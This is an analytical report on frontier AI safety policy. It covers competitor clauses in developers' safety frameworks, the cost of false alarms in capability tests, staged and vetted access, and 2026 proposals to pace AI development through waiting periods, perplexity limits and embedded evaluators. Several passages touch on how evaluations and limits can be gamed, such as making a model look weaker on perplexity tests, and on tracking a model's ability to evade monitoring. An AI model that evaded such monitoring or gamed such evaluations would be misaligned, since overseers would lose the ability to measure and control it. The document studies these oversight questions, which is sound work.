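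A developer that wants to relax its own safeguards has a reason to try harder to break its rival's. A fair comparison would test both models with the same attacks, skill and number of hours. Publishing enough detail for others to check the comparison could give attackers a working method. Independent testers could review the details privately, but OpenAI's clause doesn't require the company to use them.

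A developer that overestimates a rival's abilities or underestimates its safeguards could start the decline in standards it thinks it is responding to. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar mistake by the United States. In 1957, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own force. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

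Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms keep new capabilities private before deploying them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. OpenAI would probably have to rely on leaks, a rival's own statements or information from a government to apply its competitor clause to that rival's unreleased model.

### Who decides what counts as "meaningful"?

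OpenAI itself judges whether relaxing its safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its framework gives no number for "meaningfully". Suppose relaxing them makes an attack that would kill a million people 4% more likely. If the yearly chance of such an attack was one in 1,000, the change adds 40 expected deaths a year. If it was one in 50, the change adds 800. Two honest reviewers could agree on the 4% and still disagree about whether the increase was acceptable.

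Most developers have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The paper argues that a stated limit would make it easier to see when a company weakened its standards.

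The developer's interests can affect its judgment even when everyone involved is sincere. In Gan's model with three laboratories, each laboratory counts only a third of the extra danger its own research creates. A company that reasoned this way about its safeguards would treat a 6% increase in risk as if it were 2%. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decision, but it is responsible to the same company.

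### Does a rival's harmless release show that the alarm was false?

Suppose OpenAI delays a model after an inconclusive biological test, a rival ships a similar one, and six weeks pass without an attack. Six weeks without an attack is very little evidence that the alarm was false, though OpenAI's staff may conclude that it was.

Suppose a dangerous model of this kind would lead to one serious attack every five years on average. If OpenAI put the chance of danger at one third before the rival's release, six weeks without an attack should lower its estimate only to about 32.8%. Lowering it to 10% would take about seven and a half years without an attack. With 95% confidence, six weeks without an attack would rule out only an average rate above 26 attacks a year.

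Even these figures give too much weight to the quiet period. A person planning a biological attack might need months to obtain materials and learn laboratory techniques, so an attack that began on release day might not be visible yet. The quiet may also be due to the rival's safeguards, whereas OpenAI proposes to weaken its own.

A developer can learn more from waiting when the problem is frequent. If a dangerous model would cause 20 hacking incidents a year, it would have only about a 10% chance of causing none in six weeks. Six weeks without an incident would then be good evidence that the model isn't dangerous, provided that investigators could detect incidents and trace them to the model.

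Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back a product to learn from a rival's release. They regard this as a possible market distortion, since every firm might wait for another to take the first risk. They also find that the advantage of releasing first can lead firms to release too early. If disasters are rare, a developer that waits to see how a rival's release goes may weaken its competitive position and learn almost nothing. It would probably learn more by running its own capability evaluation on the rival's model and comparing the results.

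### The critics and the developers' replies

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest criticism. It classifies each of the framework's provisions by whether the provision demands, requests, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses an action. It concludes that the framework requests some safety measures but demands none, and allows the chief executive to deploy dangerous capabilities, "especially if other AI developers do so".

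OpenAI's policy partly addresses this criticism, since it presents the clause's conditions as a way to avoid a race to the bottom and lets the board overrule the chief executive. Coggins and colleagues answer that nothing forces the company to follow its own policy. That objection is fair, but it applies to almost any voluntary policy, so it doesn't show that the competitor clause is worse than the rest. They also object that Sam Altman helped lead the board committee that oversees these decisions, but he had left the committee a year before the study appeared.

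Critics object more specifically that OpenAI's clause lets the company weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless but doesn't require it to strengthen them when a rival is careful. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic does promise to match rivals' better safeguards, although it can also continue partly because rivals pose the same risk.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". Their scores also show how comparison could raise standards. The median company scored 18% and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%, but a company that adopted the best practices found across all 12 would have scored 54%. A developer that measured itself against its strongest competitor would have many improvements to make.

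Mowshowitz takes a position between the critics and OpenAI. He thinks a rival's recklessness can sometimes justify a change but is also an easy excuse, especially when the rival is well behind. He would make OpenAI name the rival and explain what the rival had done wrong. He also suggests that OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's and have all of the rival's protections and more, with a trusted third party checking both. In the example with three developers, these changes would stop two companies from each calling the other reckless but would still let both lower their standards close to those of the weakest developer.

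Anthropic has faced similar criticism for giving up its general promise on risk. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, signed the November 2026 statement that accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges. Anthropic responds with its argument against pausing while competitors continue.

Karnofsky complained that the old policy put pressure on the company's test findings. That complaint also supports competitor clauses, since staff may report a danger more honestly if doing so doesn't automatically stop the company. But a clause moves the pressure to other judgments. Staff who no longer need to conclude that their own model is safe may need to conclude that a rival's is unsafe, or that the extra risk isn't "meaningful". Those conclusions are even harder for outsiders to check than a capability test on the company's own model.

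Neither side has much evidence from practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on whether such measures work in the long term is limited. No company is known to have used a competitor clause so far. The worst predictions therefore haven't come true, but the clauses' defenders can't yet point to a case in which one kept a company's safeguards stronger than they would otherwise have been.

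## How can developers reduce the cost of a possible false alarm?

A developer acting alone can lose less to a false alarm by shortening the delay or by holding back less of the model. It can't keep rivals from releasing their own models in the meantime without an agreement or a law. Numbers below without a source are illustrative.

### Build the safeguards before the alarm

Suppose filters take 12 weeks to build. If a developer starts only after a capability test raises an alarm four weeks before launch, the launch slips by eight weeks. A team that had started eight weeks earlier could launch on time, as Anthropic seems to have done with Claude Opus 4.

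A developer that builds safeguards early may never need them. In the earlier example, the test flagged 27% of models. If the safeguards cost $10 million, a developer that builds them early wastes the money 73% of the time. Building early pays off only if the delay it avoids would cost more than about $27 million. That break-even figure is lower if the next model can use the same safeguards.

Anthropic has since moved this work to before training. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company said no particular security incident had prompted the decision.

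A pause like this probably slows progress only a little if research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much bigger slowdown. The pause therefore seems to do little to slow the race, but it lets Anthropic finish security work before there is a model to steal.

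Once safeguards exist, staff may switch them on at the slightest doubt, because doing so no longer delays the model. After a false alarm, users then have more requests refused instead of waiting longer for the model. Anthropic's early-2025 filters refused an extra 0.38% of requests. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would refuse 380,000 more a day until someone lifted the designation.

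### Test earlier and confirm quickly

A developer can also save time by testing during training. If a test gives a warning eight weeks before training ends, the developer can finish most of a 12-week building job before the model is ready.

Passing an early test can't clear the finished model, though, because later training can add a lot of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general ability while o3 scored 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

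Testing more often produces more false alarms. If each test has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm on a harmless model and the errors are independent, three tests have a 49% chance of raising at least one. A developer can limit the harm from false alarms by starting to build safeguards after an early alarm, but waiting until after the final test to decide about the release.

A developer can prevent a long delay after the final alarm by setting a time limit on the confirmatory test. In the earlier retest example, the wait was worthwhile only if it lasted less than about two weeks. To meet a limit that short, a developer has to choose the test and book the testers before any alarm. A short limit is realistic for hacking, where OpenAI confirmed its finding about Astra in under four weeks. It is much harder to meet in biology, since the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial spent eight weeks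 in the laboratory. A developer that wants evidence from such a trial in time would probably have to start the trial with an older model.

Rushing the retest can also make it worse at catching dangerous models. In the running example, if the share it catches fell from 90% to 70%, a model that passed would have a 16% chance of being dangerous instead of 6%.

The developer also has to set in advance what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the model ships automatically, staff who want to release it can let the deadline pass. If the full delay continues, staff who want more caution have no reason to hurry. A restricted release is a better default because neither group gets everything it wants by stalling.

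### Hold back only the risky ability

Most customers never ask an AI model to break into a computer. If a developer blocks only that ability, those customers can still use everything else and have little reason to leave, so the developer loses fewer users and people miss out on fewer benefits. OpenAI took this approach when it limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

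Defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, which makes it hard to block only the dangerous requests. Suppose that 20,000 of every million requests concern computer security, and 100 of those are dangerous. A filter that blocks 95% of the dangerous security requests and 5% of the legitimate ones would stop 95 dangerous requests and 995 legitimate ones.

Those 995 refusals are only 0.1% of all requests, but the filter would refuse one in 20 of security teams' legitimate requests, and some teams would move to a rival with looser filters. If the alarm was false, the filter would cause these losses without preventing any harm. Letting users appeal a refusal or confirm that an action is legitimate would help, although attackers would try to do the same.

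Attackers can also get around a restriction on one ability by disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on filters, because anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

### Give vetted users access first

A developer can give selected users the full model while everyone else waits. This mainly reduces the benefits people miss during the delay, and it works best when a few organisations can protect many others, for example by fixing widely used software.

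Giving vetted users access during the wait can also change the decision. In the running example, when rivals would cause 70% of the harm anyway, a full delay was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above 50%. If vetted users get 60% of the benefits during the wait, the lost benefits fall from 10 to 4, and making everyone else wait is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 30%. A single alarm put that chance at one third, so making everyone else wait would then be the better choice, provided the vetted users do no harm.

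A developer that has to decide quickly who gets access will probably choose organisations it already knows, which tend to be large. A small hospital may struggle to prove that it deserves access. Criminals can also steal or buy an approved account, so the developer still needs to monitor its vetted users.

If nobody misuses the model during this stage, the developer has learned little about the danger, because it picked people who were unlikely to attack anyone. It would do better to widen access once defenders have fixed the most serious flaws or the safeguards have withstood expert attacks.

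### Decide in advance what would end the precautions

A precautionary designation can outlast the doubt that caused it, because nobody has to revisit it. Anthropic said it might lift Claude Opus 4's safeguards after further testing, but a more useful commitment would specify the test, the passing result, the date and the person who decides.

This limits how long users put up with unnecessary refusals, and it could also shorten a delay considerably. In the running example, two passes on independent tests would lower the chance of danger from one third to below 1%.

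There is a risk that staff could try to secure a pass by training the model on similar questions or choosing test conditions in which it does badly. An outside tester who keeps the questions secret would make this harder. The developer also needs to be able to restore the designation, since better supporting software can make the same model more dangerous a year later.

### What changes if rivals face the same trigger?

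None of these measures stops a rival from taking customers during a delay. Developers could prevent this by agreeing on a shared trigger, a test result after which every participant must add safeguards or wait.

If the agreement covers every rival that could match the model, the replacement share and the harm from users moving to riskier companies both fall to about zero. The benefits people go without may rise, since customers can't get a comparable new model elsewhere. If those benefits rise from 10 to 25, a delay is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 25%, so a single alarm is enough to justify waiting.

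Under a shared trigger, a false alarm delays developers but usually has little effect on their relative position. If the test overstates the danger of every model at a certain level, it will stop all the leading developers at about the same point. But if its errors are random, it may stop only one. Suppose four developers have harmless models and the test has a 20% chance of wrongly stopping each one. A developer stopped by a false alarm then has a 51% chance of seeing all three rivals pass, and would fall behind them even though everyone followed the same rule. This should even out over many releases, but that may not help a company that loses a major contract in the meantime.

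A faulty shared test, however, can delay every developer at once. Customers can switch to a rival's model when one developer makes a mistake, but not when a shared test delays all of them. The same test could also wrongly clear dangerous models from every developer.

The developers could require two different kinds of test to flag a model before anyone has to wait. If the tests' errors are independent, this would cut false alarms from 20% to 4% of harmless models, but it would also reduce the share of dangerous models caught from 90% to 81%.

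### What did people propose in 2026?

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means controlling when AI above a given level arrives. The AI safety writer Daniel Eth, in a reaction collected in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

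#### Amodei's evaluators and waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators working inside each company, with roughly the access an employee has;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to working with the evaluators and has since begun working with some. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

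On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would let the government block releases or internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model could help improve future ones. A government agency could extend this period.

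The waiting period applies whether or not a test raises an alarm, and the developer could still sell the model during that time. Customers would lose little, and rivals would face the same wait, so if the wait proved unnecessary, the main harm would be slower research. But the wait doesn't stop a customer from using the model for a cyberattack.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, while a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes for the sake of argument that there are only six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement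 and extremely powerful AI, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

#### Pachocki's limits and Kaplan's reply

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

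Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One requirement for crossing a limit might be a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70.

Developers could pass through that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Crossing the range would take about 11 months at the older rate but seven weeks at the newer one. Developers who wait until they reach one limit to start preparing for the next may not have enough time.

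On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a post with two principles. OpenAI wants "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. Landymore reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and people become more capable. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, thought this amounted to no limits.

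Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss figures. He supports shared measures but thinks a limit shouldn't be based on loss alone, partly because loss ignores reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 for general ability against o3's 149 (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

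Such a limit could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

#### What is voluntary, and who checks?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amodei says the accord also encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

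| Proposal | Is it voluntary? | Who would verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | A request to the US government | The proposed international effort would have to work this out |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Voluntary for now; he wants a legal requirement | The evaluators themselves, from groups such as METR |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | No, it would be law | Embedded evaluators, with a government agency setting the length |
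| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Embedded evaluators could check it |
| Pachocki's perplexity limits | Yes, as a shared industry commitment | He names nobody to judge compliance |
| Kaplan's additional measures | Meant to supplement those limits | Evaluators would need access to finished models and research records |
| OpenAI's November principles | A starting point for shared standards | OpenAI separately supports independent assessments required by law |
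| White House accord | Yes | Outside auditors hired by the companies |

### Can competitors legally agree to wait?

American competition law treats some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, argued in a comment to the US antitrust agencies that collaborations should be judged by whether they are likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A joint delay restricts output for a while, and if the alarm were false, the companies could not cite a safety benefit to justify it.

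Developers who coordinate for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation could discourage joint testing and information sharing, even when they are clearly useful.

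An article in Lawfare suggests that the US agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies develop a shared test, but it wouldn't necessarily let them agree to stop selling a model that fails it. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors can discuss safety. Constantin reports that the European Union has no equivalent because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and its only similar protection for shared standards covers sustainability.

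A law would avoid much of the problem, since the government would impose the delay instead of the companies agreeing on it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory rules but will work on voluntary standards in the meantime.

### Developers outside the agreement

A joint delay protects a developer only from competitors that also join it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that there was "zero chance" of one, because Elon Musk would never slow down. In September Musk endorsed the call by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writing "Dario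 is right", but agreeing in a post is much easier than delaying a model.

The longer a joint delay lasts, the more outsiders matter. The best open-weight model is about three months behind, so a six-week delay could end before outsiders caught up, but a year-long delay could not. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take a slowdown of many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

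Companies may also be tempted to leave an agreement not to train stronger models. If they continue their research, they accumulate improvements they aren't using. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly, and that outsiders could steal the unused ideas. They still support perplexity limits, because the benefit of the time gained may outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress.

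### Measuring every company in the same way

Perplexity scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its score per token look better. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,040 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. If training had to stop once loss per token fell below 0.70, only the second model would be affected.

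Measuring the loss per character would fix that problem, but the companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI measured its published figures on its own computer code, which it can't easily give to its rivals. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could create a shared dataset fairly easily. The organisation would have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it.

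Companies could also make a capable model look weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contained a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but might need to inspect the training data and methods to find subtler ones. The auditor would then see some of the company's most valuable secrets.

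### Do the rules protect the companies proposing them?

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that leading AI companies could use safety rules to shut out competition. It compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generic drugs never reach the market. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

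The concern is reasonable, because the same requirement can take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. Lehane says OpenAI wants the rules to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable models. That would spare most startups, though not a small company that built such a model.

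Some of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as self-protection because they would leave Anthropic more exposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with a federal AI law should not shield companies from lawsuits, and that states should usually be free to pass stricter rules.

The charge is strongest when a rule depends on restricted release. Anthropic and OpenAI could comply with a rule that required developers to keep control of any released model above a shared threshold, but the rule would keep open-weight models above that threshold off the market, including any flagged by a false alarm.
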